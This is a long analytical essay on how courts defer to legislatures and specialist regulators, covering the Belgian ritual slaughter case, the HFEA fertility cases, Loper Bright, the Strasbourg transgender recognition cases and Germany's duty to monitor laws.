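A legislature can consider objections seriously and still leave its text unchanged, as Parliament did with the advertising ban. The most convincing sign that it had considered them was the minister's refusal to say that the bill was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. A government holding a debate only to impress judges would be unlikely to volunteer such doubts.

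In *Hirst*, the government's justification for the prisoner voting ban changed. When Parliament passed the latest legislation, ministers described the ban as an additional punishment, but the government later told the Strasbourg court that it promoted civic responsibility. The Court accepted the newer aim as implicit in the older one. A stricter judge might have treated it as a justification that lawyers devised later.

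The majority in the Belgian case said that a measure is proportionate only if no less intrusive one could achieve its aim. Three of the seven judges disagreed. Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Kūris, replied that the Court had rejected this requirement for general rules in *Animal Defenders*, where it asked only whether the legislature had stayed within its margin. Judge Yüksel agreed. Koskelo added that a state that has examined the alternatives will find it easier to show that it stayed within its margin. Examining alternatives therefore belongs on the checklist even if it is not a requirement.

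The Belgian record does well on consultation, adverse advice and alternatives, but less well on the treatment of similar conduct, because the decrees exempt hunting, fishing and pest control. The Muslim applicants alleged that the regions had never examined in good faith how to reduce suffering in industrial meat production, and that the real target was Muslim ritual slaughter. The Court thought hunting and fish farming too different to compare, partly because farmed fish die in an aquatic environment. Writing from an animal welfare viewpoint, Verniers (2024) objects in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* that fish in water still have welfare needs. She is right that, although a different setting may call for a different method of killing, it does not show that the suffering matters less.

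### Can a careful debate still oppress a minority?

Graham Zellick KC argues that the Belgian judgment weakened the test of necessity and failed to protect minorities from the majority, according to the New Law Journal's *Strasbourg’s silence on ritual slaughter sparks outrage* (2025). Ní Chinnéide and Van de Graaf similarly warn that consultation can become "an empty procedural guarantee" if legislators hear a minority and then disregard it. They also cite research which found that the women concerned had no voice in the debates on the French and Belgian face veil bans, which the Court nevertheless accepted.

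The Court could have avoided the mistake over face veils by reading the record more critically. The worry about consultation is harder to answer, because a parliament can listen to every objection and still override the minority by 88 votes to none. In a case about the publication of taxpayers' data, Judge Kūris called this kind of review a "lifebelt for the Court" for when it is unwilling to criticise a measure harshly.

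The main reply is that a good record gives the legislature's judgment more weight but does not decide the case. The court must still ask whether the law strikes a fair balance, and *Hirst* shows that some laws fall outside even a wide margin. In the Belgian case, however, the Court did little to examine that balance. It accepted that the applicants' beliefs forbade stunning and that it could not judge those beliefs. It then counted reversible stunning as a concession to the applicants, although they had said it was no use to them.

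A court can avoid this without taking sides in a religious dispute. It can assume that the applicants describe their beliefs correctly, then ask how much they lose and whether the gain for animals justifies that loss. The decrees might well have survived this test, since the applicants could still buy imported meat and had not shown that it had become harder to find, but the Court would have given them a direct answer. Yüksel, who agreed with the result, also wanted closer attention to the balance.

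### Writing for the judges

Once legislators know which signs of deliberation courts reward, their lawyers can supply them. Governments can pay for consultations, and ministers can read out paragraphs on proportionality that nobody in the chamber has thought about. This problem is partly offset because opponents can attack what a government puts in writing, as they can with the scientific reasons required under *Pfizer*. A government that publishes evidence against its own measure to impress a court also gives that evidence to voters and the opposition.

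That answer works only if judges assess the content of the legislative record. A court impressed by the number of hearings will encourage more hearings. A short record may be adequate if legislators addressed the point in dispute. For a ban on boiling lobsters, one page explaining why legislators accepted or rejected the evidence that lobsters feel pain would be worth more than a long consultation on the restaurant trade.

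### Should courts grade parliamentary speech?

In the United Kingdom, Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 is also a constitutional obstacle to procedural review, because it prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. Lewis (2006) considered *Hirst* against this background in *Difficult and slippery terrain*. In practice, a debate is an uncertain guide to why a law passed, because members vote for different reasons and many never speak. Members might also speak less freely if they expected a judge to assess their arguments.

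In *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the UK Supreme Court upheld a rule that generally limits child tax credit to two children per family. Lord Reed held that judges may look at parliamentary debates to see whether Parliament considered an issue, but may not assess how well it reasoned. If Parliament considered the rule's effect on Convention rights, the court can give weight to that. If not, the court decides without that help but does not count the omission against the law.

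Courts can still use much of the checklist after this ruling. A judge can establish when a consultation took place, or whether an expert's warning reached Parliament, without saying that anyone argued badly. *Hirst* is also easier to reconcile with *SC* than it first appears, because the Strasbourg Court mentioned the missing debate when deciding how much weight to give Parliament's position, but condemned the ban for its indiscriminate effect.

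Under *SC*, British courts are more forgiving towards Parliament than the EU courts are towards the Commission. If Parliament banned the live boiling of lobsters on a hunch and a restaurant challenged the ban under the Human Rights Act, the challenge would not succeed merely because there was no scientific assessment, as it would under *Pfizer*. The court would have to examine the evidence itself, and could still find the ban proportionate.

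## Deferring to a specialist regulator

Parliament often sets the outer limits in a statute and leaves the hard cases to a standing body. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority decides which fertility treatments clinics may offer and which research on embryos may go ahead. Courts have a strong epistemic ground for deferring to it, because its members know far more about embryos than judges do. The democratic ground applies only indirectly, since the members are unelected but an elected Parliament gave them their powers and can overrule them.

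### What Parliament fixed and what it delegated

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 followed a 1984 report by a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Parliament settled some questions in the Act itself. Nobody may create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence, and clinics need a donor's written consent before they store eggs or sperm. (Natallie Evans lost her case because of the Act's consent rules.) No licence can allow research on an embryo more than 14 days old. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock admitted the number was arbitrary but wanted a clear limit, because "everyone can count up to 14". The limit also had a biological basis, since the first trace of the body's axis appears at about 14 days and an embryo rarely splits into twins after that.

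Parliament left much else to the Authority, which licenses clinics and research projects, writes a code of practice and decides whether people may take eggs or sperm abroad.

Ministers appoint the Authority's members. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority ex parte DB* (1997) explains that between a third and a half of them had to be doctors, people who worked with eggs, sperm or embryos, or people who had commissioned or funded research on eggs, sperm or embryos. The other members come from outside the field, and the chair must too. Baroness Deech, a lawyer who chaired the Authority from 1994 to 2002, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that she had no biology O-level, the school exam that British pupils once took at 16.

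### Two cases in which the courts held back

In 2002 a fertility clinic and a patient known as H challenged the Authority's advice that doctors should transfer no more than three embryos at a time. The limit was meant to prevent multiple pregnancies, which are riskier for mothers and babies. Medical Law Reports' *R (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and H) v HFEA* (2002) lists among the issues whether courts could use judicial review to resolve a scientific debate. The Court of Appeal thought they could not. It accepted that the Authority, like any public body, must act lawfully, but reasonable scientific disagreement about the limit did not make the advice irrational. H was only asking for permission to bring a full claim, so the ruling is a fairly modest precedent.

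The second case raised an ethical question. Raj and Shahana Hashmi's son Zain had beta thalassaemia, a serious blood disorder, and needed a transplant from a donor with matching tissue. The Authority allowed their clinic to test embryos for the disease and for a tissue match, so that their next child could be a donor for Zain. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that the Authority had no power to allow the second test. The Act let it license tests of whether embryos were "suitable" to place in a woman, and she said "suitable" meant capable of becoming a healthy child.

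She won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and, in 2005, in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The Law Lords held unanimously that an embryo's suitability could depend on what the mother wanted. *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* (Dyer, 2005) reports that Lord Hoffmann thought the Authority's discretion could extend even to choosing a child's sex for social reasons, though it was unlikely to allow this. Because Parliament had known about sex selection but had not mentioned it in the Act, he inferred that it meant to leave the matter to the Authority. Lord Brown expected Parliament to act "at once" if the Authority ever proposed to license sex selection for social reasons.

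*What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, a commentary published by the fertility charity PET, notes that the judges considered only whether the Act gave the Authority the power to decide. They did not say whether it is right to create a child partly as a donor. The commentary also points out that a ruling for Quintavalle would have made the embryo test illegal while leaving Mrs Hashmi free to conceive repeatedly and abort any foetus that did not match. The Strasbourg Court condemned a similar inconsistency in *Costa and Pavan*.

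### Two cases in which the Authority had to reconsider

Stephen Blood caught meningitis in February 1995 and fell into a coma. At his wife Diane's request, doctors took sperm from him shortly before he died. He had never given written consent, so British clinics could not use the sperm. Mrs Blood asked to take it to Belgium, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority refused.

The Court of Appeal agreed with the Authority about treatment in Britain. It also said that Parliament had delegated decisions in this "difficult and delicate area" and that courts should be slow to interfere. But it set aside the refusal because the Authority had overlooked two points. First, Mrs Blood had a right under European Community law to receive medical treatment in another member state, so the Authority needed a good reason to obstruct it. Second, the Authority seemed to fear setting a precedent,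 but the judgment had now made clear that storing sperm without written consent was unlawful, so there should be no more such cases. The Court did not order the Authority to allow the export, but the Authority allowed it soon afterwards.

The later case concerned a woman known as A, who learned at 21 that she had cancer and had three eggs frozen in 2008. She signed a form allowing the clinic to keep them after her death, but nobody gave her the separate form for saying how they should be used. According to her mother, A told her in January 2010, when A knew she was dying, "I want you to carry my babies." A died in 2011. Her parents asked to send the eggs to the United States, where a clinic would fertilise them with donor sperm for her mother to carry. A committee of the Authority refused because it thought there was too little evidence that A had given informed consent to this plan.

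The High Court upheld the refusal, but in *Mr & Mrs M v HFEA* (2016) the Court of Appeal identified three errors. The committee had misstated the evidence, for instance by saying there was no evidence that A had consented to the use of her eggs after her death. It had not explained why A needed information about matters such as the risks to her mother, who could judge those for herself. It had also not asked what information the Act required in A's circumstances. The Act requires only "such relevant information as is proper", which can vary from person to person.

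The High Court judge had read the refusal generously, taking "no evidence of consent" to mean "no evidence of fully informed consent". Lady Justice Arden replied that this approach "camouflages the presence of the misstatement". Her point applies to deference generally, because a judge who rewrites a regulator's reasons to fix their flaws is deferring to reasoning the regulator may never have used.

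The Authority could fairly complain that Arden came close to weighing the evidence herself. She suggested that A may have wanted to leave the details to her parents, and imagined what A might have said, though she admitted that A had never used those words. But recognising a signed form and a mother's testimony as evidence takes no expertise in fertility treatment. Arden also raised her reading only as a possibility the committee should have considered, and she sent the application back for the committee to decide.

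### What the cases have in common

| Case | The dispute | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre* (2002) | How many embryos doctors should transfer | Left the scientific judgment to the Authority |
| *Quintavalle* (2005) | Whether the Authority could license tissue typing | Interpreted the Act itself, then left the ethical choice to the Authority |
| *Blood* (1997) | Whether to allow export without written consent | Required the Authority to consider two points it had missed |
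| *M* (2016) | Whether A had consented to the plan for her eggs | Required the Authority to assess the evidence again |

These cases suggest that courts defer to the Authority's clinical and ethical judgments within the Act, but give it little deference on what the Act means and little protection when its reasoning is faulty. In *Quintavalle*, the Law Lords worked out the meaning of "suitable" for themselves rather than deferring to the Authority's expertise, and concluded that Parliament had chosen a word broad enough to leave the decision to the Authority.

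The Authority can also lose on the meaning of the Act, since expertise in embryology does not help anyone interpret the Act's procedural rules. WLR Daily's *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and another) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2013) reports a High Court ruling that the Authority could not make a new licence condition take effect before the clinic had been through the whole statutory process, including any appeal.

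The distinction is less clear when a statutory word calls for an ethical judgment. Whether information is "proper" for a dying woman is partly a question of law, but it also depends on how much a person must understand before others should act on her wishes. The Court of Appeal corrected the committee's approach to that question without answering it, which seems a sensible division of labour.

### *Loper Bright*

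American courts used to defer to regulators on the meaning of statutes too. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The US Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), which concerned whether a federal agency could make herring fishermen pay for the observers it placed on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reading persuasive, but they need not accept it just because the statute is unclear.

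This brought American law closer to the British approach. Roberts also accepted that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by using the word "appropriate", and that a court should then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. An American judge could treat "suitable" in the British Act the same way. She might still question Lord Hoffmann's inference from Parliament's silence about sex selection, because *Loper Bright* rejected the presumption that Congress means to leave a decision to the agency when a statute is silent or ambiguous.

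Justice Kagan argued in dissent that questions of interpretation often depend on scientific or policy judgments. One of her examples was when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on the regulation of medicines. She is right that judges can't settle this with a dictionary. The majority answered that judges can listen to the agency's scientists without being bound by them, which is roughly what British judges do. That causes few problems when the science is clear. When it isn't, judges may make a technical choice that Congress would probably have preferred to leave to the agency.

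### An adviser without power to decide

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a much weaker body, the Animal Sentience Committee, which cannot stop a policy and whose advice ministers may reject. The Committee may report on whether the government, in making or carrying out a policy, has had "all due regard" to the policy's possible adverse effects on the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The minister must respond in Parliament within three months, not counting long parliamentary breaks. The Act covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as lobsters.

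The Committee started work in 2023 and has published a few reports, mostly on individual policies. Its influence is hard to judge from these reports, because officials may improve a policy early to avoid criticism, and nobody outside would know. Ministers may also accept a recommendation about procedure without changing what happens to any animal.

The Committee makes no decision for a court to defer to, but its report could affect how far the court defers to the minister. If the Committee found that officials had never considered how a policy would affect lobsters, the minister could hardly ask for deference on the ground that the government had weighed the matter. He could overcome this problem with a detailed reply, but the 2022 Act requires only a response, not the scientific reasons required under *Pfizer*.

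The advisory model keeps the moral choice with politicians whom voters can remove. Its weakness is that they can ignore the advice, and the animals affected can't vote. The fertility authority's decisions bind clinics, so its advantages and faults both have larger effects.

### Capture, narrow membership and decisions without a vote

A regulator that depends on an industry for its knowledge may come to share the industry's outlook, which political scientists call capture. The Authority seems vulnerable to this because it needs members who know the field and most patients pay private clinics for their treatment. Peers complained in Hansard's *Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026) that the Authority cannot fine clinics and has little control over the unproven extras they sell. This could be a sign of capture, but Parliament's failure to give the Authority stronger powers explains it equally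 well.

In the same debate Lord Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing, criticised the Authority's inspectors. He said they praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. He also said some of the second inspection team worked in private practice and were jealous. His account is one-sided, but if he is right, professionals on a regulator may use it to harm rivals as well as to help friends. Judges can deal with an individual's conflict of interest through the ordinary rule against bias, but they have no comparable rule for a regulator whose members share the same moral outlook.

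The Authority's membership may well be narrow in that sense. The Act reserves places for people who work with embryos but none for people who object to embryo research in principle, and few objectors would want to license it anyway. The best reply is that Parliament has already decided to allow the research, so the Authority need not reopen the question with every application. That reply is persuasive for a routine research licence, but much less so for tissue typing, which Parliament had not considered in 1990.

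Some people see the distance from politics as an advantage. Gresham College's *Ethics, embryos and infertility* quotes the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards, who in 1971 proposed an independent body free of partisan politics. The campaign group Human Genetics Alert disagreed, warning that the Authority's decisions under an outdated Act could be criticised as "usurping the role of Parliament".

Lord Brown's answer was that Parliament can always step in. It did so in 2008, when it amended the 1990 Act to ban choosing a child's sex for social reasons and to allow tissue typing only to help a sibling with a serious medical condition. But that was three years after *Quintavalle*, and it required a government willing to find time for a bill. Baroness Deech said in June 2026 that Parliament had updated the Act by statute only once. A court that relies on Parliament to correct the regulator should therefore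 consider how likely Parliament is to look at the question.

Parliament used a better arrangement for mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain genetic diseases. Both Houses voted in 2015 to permit it, and the Authority now decides whether each family qualifies. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*, Baroness Scotland asked whether peers were about to "abrogate" their responsibility by leaving doubts to an outside agency. A vote on the principle largely meets her concern, provided members understand what they are approving. Courts then have reason to respect the permission because Parliament voted for it, and to respect the individual licences because the Authority has the expertise to assess each case.

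### Reform and embryo models

In 2023 the Authority proposed changes to the law, including a power to fine clinics, simpler consent rules and a more flexible way to respond to new science. Baroness Deech, moving the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, asked for a select committee and a draft bill, and said the government was still deciding how to proceed. She also suggested allowing ministers to extend the 14-day limit by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament can usually reject but not amend.

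The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, a Catholic institute's response to the 2023 proposals, warned that they could lead to experiments on "unborn children outside the womb up to viability" without full parliamentary scrutiny. That is a worst-case reading, but the concern about scrutiny is reasonable. Courts can quash a statutory instrument but not an Act, so moving the limit out of the Act would also let scientists or campaigners challenge each extension more effectively than they can challenge the present limit.

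The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, has been reviewing the 14-day rule since early 2025. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced a meeting of more than 100 people from across the country to discuss the rule. The Council says it wants to give the government evidence on the options and does not aim to promote any of them. Parliament can learn from such a meeting what people think after hearing the arguments, but the meeting does not have the authority of a vote.

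Embryo models raise a harder question for the courts. Scientists grow them from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, to imitate the early stages of development. The Authority treats current models as outside the Act, and British researchers follow a voluntary code. Deech told the Lords that the models "may verge on becoming real human embryos" and wanted the law to regulate them separately. The French parliament periodically revises a general bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision might mean for the models.

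If Parliament does nothing, British judges may have to decide whether an advanced model is an "embryo". They faced a similar question over cloning, which involves no fertilisation, because the 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". The High Court held that this definition did not cover cloned embryos, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, as *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* (Dyer, 2002) reports. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal in 2003. It reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body and would not have left out an identical organism because of how scientists made it.

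That reasoning is harder to apply to a model that resembles an embryo in some ways but could never develop into a baby. The Authority's scientists can tell a court how close the resemblance is, but they have no special authority on how close it must be before the 14-day limit should apply. A judge who looked for the answer in the 1990 Act would be attributing to Parliament a choice it never made.

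## When earlier deference must be reconsidered

Nobody could grow a model embryo from stem cells when Parliament passed the 1990 Act. Laws often remain in force after the knowledge behind them is out of date, and so do the judgments that upheld them. A court that defers on an unsettled question should therefore say what would lead it to reconsider.

Whether a court must reconsider its earlier deference depends on why it deferred. If it deferred on epistemic grounds, because the facts were uncertain, new evidence can end the deference. If it deferred on democratic grounds, because the legislature should settle contested moral questions, the court should ask whether moral views have changed or whether the legislature has stopped dealing with the question. The Strasbourg Court confused these two inquiries for sixteen years in its cases on the legal recognition of transgender people.

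### From *Rees* to *Sheffield and Horsham*

The applicants in these cases, whom the judgments call "transsexuals", had all had surgery and wanted the law to recognise their new sex. Britain let them change their names, passports and driving licences, but the birth register still recorded their sex at birth, which determined whom they could marry and when they could draw a pension.

| Case | Vote on Article 8 | The science | Other states |
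|---|---|---|---|
| *Rees* (1986) | 12–3 for the UK | Surgery could not give all the biological characteristics of the other sex | "Little common ground" |
| *Cossey* (1990) | 10–8 for the UK | No significant developments since *Rees* | As diverse as in 1986 |
| *B v France* (1992) | 15–6 against France | Some uncertainty remained | No sufficiently broad consensus |
| *Sheffield and Horsham* (1998) | 11–9 for the UK | Causes still in doubt | No common approach to the consequences |
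| *Goodwin* (2002) | 17–0 against the UK | Not decisive | International trend more important than a common approach |

In *Rees*, the European Court of Human Rights allowed a wide margin because the law across Europe seemed to be "in a transitional stage". Mr Rees was also asking the state to act by changing its whole system of registering births, which the Court thought would impose new duties on everyone else. But the Court left the matter to the United Kingdom only "for the time being", and said states should keep the need for legal measures under review in light of scientific and societal developments.

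Four years later, in *Cossey*, the European Court of Human Rights said that nobody had informed it of any significant scientific developments. It conceded that some states had changed their laws. The majority called these changes "certain developments", but two of the dissenters objected that they were "clear developments".

In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France's rules harmed Miss B. enough to breach her rights, even though the science and the practice of European states were still unsettled. The Court found that she was worse off than the British applicants, since French courts had refused to let her take a female forename and her sex appeared in the identification number on her payslips. It held that her daily situation, taken as a whole, was incompatible with respect for her private life.

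In *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the next British applicants before the European Court of Human Rights relied on new research. Professor Gooren, a Dutch specialist, argued that the brain also has a sex, which can differ from that of the rest of the body. The majority replied that his views lacked universal support and that the applicants had not shown any findings that "settle conclusively" the doubts about the causes of transsexualism. Judge Casadevall, dissenting, said that this was "a very difficult thing to require them to do".

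The campaign group Liberty had surveyed 37 European countries for the Court. According to seven of the nine dissenters, 23 allowed some change to the birth certificate, only four expressly prohibited it, and the position in the rest was unclear. The majority answered that these countries had no common approach to the consequences for marriage, parenthood or privacy. The seven thought that the majority had asked for too much uniformity, and that respect for privacy should not depend on "exact science".

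The majority also noted that the United Kingdom seemed to have taken no steps to review its law, despite two requests. It found no violation but asked for a review a third time. Sir John Freeland, the British judge, voted with the majority "after much hesitation". He warned that further inaction, together with developments elsewhere, could tip the balance towards finding a violation.

### What changed in *Goodwin*

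Unlike other women, Christine Goodwin could not draw her state pension at 60, and she feared that her national insurance number would reveal her past to employers. In July 2002 the Grand Chamber ruled unanimously for her and another applicant, known as I. (*The ‘Common European Approach', ‘International Trends', and the Evolution of Human Rights*, 2019). The Court's reasoning differed from that of the 1998 judgment in three ways.

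The causes of the condition were still unknown, but the Court now held that the state of science provided no "determining argument". It thought it more significant that doctors recognised the condition and the National Health Service paid for treatment.

Second, the Court no longer looked for a common European approach to every consequence of recognition, and gave more weight to a "continuing international trend" towards social acceptance and legal recognition. The number of European states granting full recognition had not risen since 1998, and Liberty's new evidence came mostly from outside Europe, so the Court's test had changed more than the facts in Europe.

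Third, the British government had not acted on its own review. In April 1999 it had set up a working group, with terms of reference that echoed Strasbourg's phrase about scientific and societal developments. The group reported a year later, listing three options that ranged from no change to full recognition, and suggested a public consultation. The Court of Appeal, in a case about a transgender woman's marriage, asked what the government had done since. The European Court of Human Rights' *I. v. the United Kingdom* (2002) quotes the judges' "dismay" at learning that the government had taken no steps and intended none.

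The Strasbourg Court concluded that the United Kingdom could no longer rely on its margin of appreciation to refuse legal gender recognition, but could still choose how to provide it. Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

### Was it the science or the values?

Very little of the change came from better science. The question of what causes a person to be transgender had troubled the Court since 1986 and was still open in 2002. The medical fact the Court relied on in *Goodwin* was already known in 1986. The health service had paid for Mr Rees's surgery, but the Court was not persuaded by his lawyers' argument that this was a reason to recognise its result.

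The bench had changed too. Only four of the 17 judges in *Goodwin* and *I.* had also sat in *Sheffield and Horsham*, so new judges may explain part of the result. But two of the four, Jungwiert and Butkevych, had changed their minds, voting for the United Kingdom in 1998 and against it four years later. The other two, Wildhaber and Palm, had already dissented in 1998.

Evidence about the law's effects did play a part. Governments had warned that recognition would cause trouble for family law, insurance and public records. By 2002 many countries had tried it, and the Court found no sign of substantial harm to the public interest. A court can use such evidence without knowing what causes the condition.

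The Court had probably been asking the wrong scientific question. Even if Professor Gooren had proved his theory, the government could still have said that the register recorded bodies at birth, and Miss Sheffield would have suffered the same embarrassment when disclosing her former identity if he had been refuted. A court that defers because the science is uncertain should first check whether resolving the uncertainty would affect its decision.

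When the Court decided *Goodwin*, there was no recent decision by elected representatives to respect, because the government had not acted on its own report. This weakens the objection that, if the decision rested on values, Parliament should have responded to them and not the judges. The objection would be strong if Parliament had debated recognition and rejected it. It has more force against the idea of a "trend", which is vaguer than a count of laws and easier for a sympathetic judge to find. In *S.H. v Austria* the Court saw a clear trend towards allowing egg donation and still upheld the ban. *Goodwin* differed because the Court saw no serious competing interest and had warned the same state three times.

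### Recognition since *Goodwin*

Later cases have mostly concerned the conditions that states attach to legal gender recognition. In *A.P., Garçon and Nicot v France* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not make recognition depend on sterilisation. It applied the same principle to a Czech surgery requirement in *T.H. v the Czech Republic* (2025). The problem was that the state had made people give up their physical integrity to enjoy their private life, and the cause of their condition was irrelevant to that.

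The applicant in *T.H.* was non-binary. Verfassungsblog's *A Door Opened, But Not Fully* (2025) says they were the first non-binary person to bring such a case, and criticises the Court for recasting the claim in terms of male and female. PILA's *ECtHR Reaffirms Ban on Forced Sterilisation but Fails to Recognise Non-Binary Identities* (2025) adds that the Court recognised no duty to offer neutral gender markers. Two years earlier, in *Y v France*, the Court had allowed France to refuse a neutral entry to an intersex person. It cited the lack of a European consensus and again asked for the area to remain under review, so its position on this question is roughly what it was in *Rees*.

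Recent change has also come from European Union law. In *Shipov*, decided in March 2026, the EU's Court of Justice held that Bulgaria must let a transgender citizen amend her entry in the civil register, because the refusal obstructed her right to move freely between member states. In *From recognition to positive obligations*, Genovese (2026) points out that no other member state had recognised the change, so the ruling extends to how a state organises its own register. She also criticises the Court for not making clear whether the state must recognise sex, gender or gender identity.

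In 2023, Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation in effect ruled out legal gender recognition for trans people. It reversed that position on 22 July 2026 and decided in favour of four applicants, according to Watermark Out News' *Top Bulgarian court rules government must legally recognize trans people* (2026). TGEU's *Joint statement* (2026) says the ruling covers gender markers, names and personal identification numbers. Campaigners still want a statute, since people otherwise have to go to court one by one.

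Reconsideration can also restrict legal gender recognition. Hungary banned it in 2020 and wrote the ban into its constitution in 2025, as European Law Blog's *An unorthodox use of the GDPR* explains. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court held in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate. The court was interpreting a statute, and its ruling left the certificate valid for other purposes. But the case shows that the consequences of recognition, which divided the Strasbourg judges in 1998, are still in dispute.

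### The German duty to monitor and revise

Strasbourg asked the United Kingdom to keep its law under review but attached no penalty for failing to do so. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further, at least in principle, by ruling that a legislature has a constitutional duty to monitor whether the facts behind a law still hold and to amend the law if they do not. Three judgments explain the duty.

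In *Kalkar* (1978), a farmer challenged the licence for a nearby fast breeder reactor on the lower Rhine, and an administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could lawfully permit a technology whose dangers nobody fully understood. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act, reasoning that under uncertainty the political choice belongs first to the legislature and the government. But it added that the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider if new developments that it could not have foreseen cast decisive doubt on the basis of its decision. This test is demanding, since a risk that legislators knew about from the start does not meet it.

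*Co-determination* (1979) concerned a 1976 law that gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers but left shareholders with the deciding vote. Employers predicted that the law would make these companies unmanageable. The Court allowed the legislature to rely on its own, more hopeful forecast because the legislature had used the available information and the forecast was defensible. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, the legislature would have to correct the law.

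The judgment also describes three levels of review. A court may look only for obvious error, ask whether the legislature's assessment is defensible, or examine its content intensively. The level depends on the subject, how reliably anyone can assess it, and the importance of the interests at stake.

The second abortion judgment (1993) made the duty continuous. Parliament had replaced criminal punishment in early pregnancy with compulsory counselling, which it hoped would protect unborn life better. The Court objected to parts of the scheme but allowed the legislature to try this approach. The legislature then had to find out whether it worked, without waiting for a surprising development. It had to ensure that officials systematically collected and analysed data, including the number of abortions and how that number compared with the numbers of pregnancies, births and women of childbearing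 age. The Court suggested regular government reports and held that the legislature could not abolish the federal abortion statistics, as the new law had tried to do.

The duty to gather data is the easiest for a court to enforce, because a judge can see whether the statistics exist. The duty to amend is much weaker, and few laws fail the test for it. In a 1981 case about aircraft noise, the Court said it would find a breach only if a once-valid law had evidently become intolerable and the legislature had still done nothing or had taken obviously mistaken measures.

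The law setting cash benefits for asylum seekers failed a similar test. The legislature fixed the amounts in 1993 and had not raised them by 2012, although prices had risen by more than 30 per cent and the statute provided for annual adjustment. The Court found the benefits evidently insufficient. This case was unusually easy because there is an accepted way to measure inflation. No comparable index shows when the evidence about fast breeder reactors, or about what lobsters feel, has changed enough to require a court to reconsider its earlier deference.

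The German court also relied on science more openly than Strasbourg did in cases on transgender recognition. In 2005 it said that important assumptions behind the Transsexuals Act of 1980 were no longer scientifically tenable. In 2011 it suspended the Act's requirement that applicants be infertile and have surgery. The science was relevant because legislators had based the Act on the assumption that a transgender person would want surgery, and researchers had since found that many did not.

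### Which date counts?

A court that considers changed facts has to choose which date's facts to judge by. In *S.H. v Austria* (2011), the Strasbourg Court looked mainly at whether the ban on egg donation was justified in 1999, when Austria's Constitutional Court had considered it. This was fair to the Austrian legislature, which could not have taken account of laws that other countries passed later, but less helpful to couples who wanted treatment in 2011. The Strasbourg Court observed that the Austrian parliament had not yet thoroughly reassessed its rules in light of scientific and social developments.

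Austria allowed egg donation in 2015, probably less because of the Strasbourg warning than because of a ruling by its own Constitutional Court. In 2013 that court struck down the exclusion of lesbian couples from fertility treatment with donated sperm and gave parliament until the end of 2014 to replace the rule, a deadline that forced the government to reopen the statute.

### Changed facts in the United States and Canada

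In *United States v Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of "filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat). The Court said that if a statute depends on a particular state of facts, someone may challenge it "by showing to the court that those facts have ceased to exist".

A manufacturer did that, and in 1972 a federal court in Illinois held that the same Act could no longer bar its product, since shops could by then lawfully sell very similar imitation milks. Such challenges rarely succeed, because rational-basis review is so lenient. The principle still matters for a law justified by uncertainty, such as the Tennessee ban in *Skrmetti*, because better evidence could remove the uncertainty without proving that the legislature was wrong when it passed the law.

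Courts can also misuse the principle. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because Congress had relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Justice Ginsburg compared this to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Her point applies to any protective law. For example, few animals may suffer under a ban either because the ban is unnecessary or because it is working.

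*Carter v Canada* (2015) is the fullest example of a court reopening a question because the evidence had changed. In 1993 the Canadian Supreme Court had upheld the ban on assisting suicide by five votes to four. The majority relied partly on broad agreement among Western countries that only a complete ban could protect vulnerable people. By the time of *Carter*, several places had years of experience with regulated assisted dying. A trial judge in British Columbia heard evidence from those places, including testimony from experts who were cross-examined. She found that doctors could assess patients' competence and that careful safeguards could limit the risk of abuse. Her judgment was the one cited in *Nicklinson*, soon after an appeal court had overturned it.

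The Supreme Court unanimously restored her conclusion. It held that a trial judge may depart from a higher court's precedent if the case raises a new legal issue, or if a change in circumstances or evidence "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate". The case met both conditions. Canadian courts had developed stricter tests for laws that go further than their purpose requires, so the outcome did not depend on the evidence alone. The Court still thought Parliament deserved considerable deference on how to regulate assisted dying, but less on whether to prohibit it completely.

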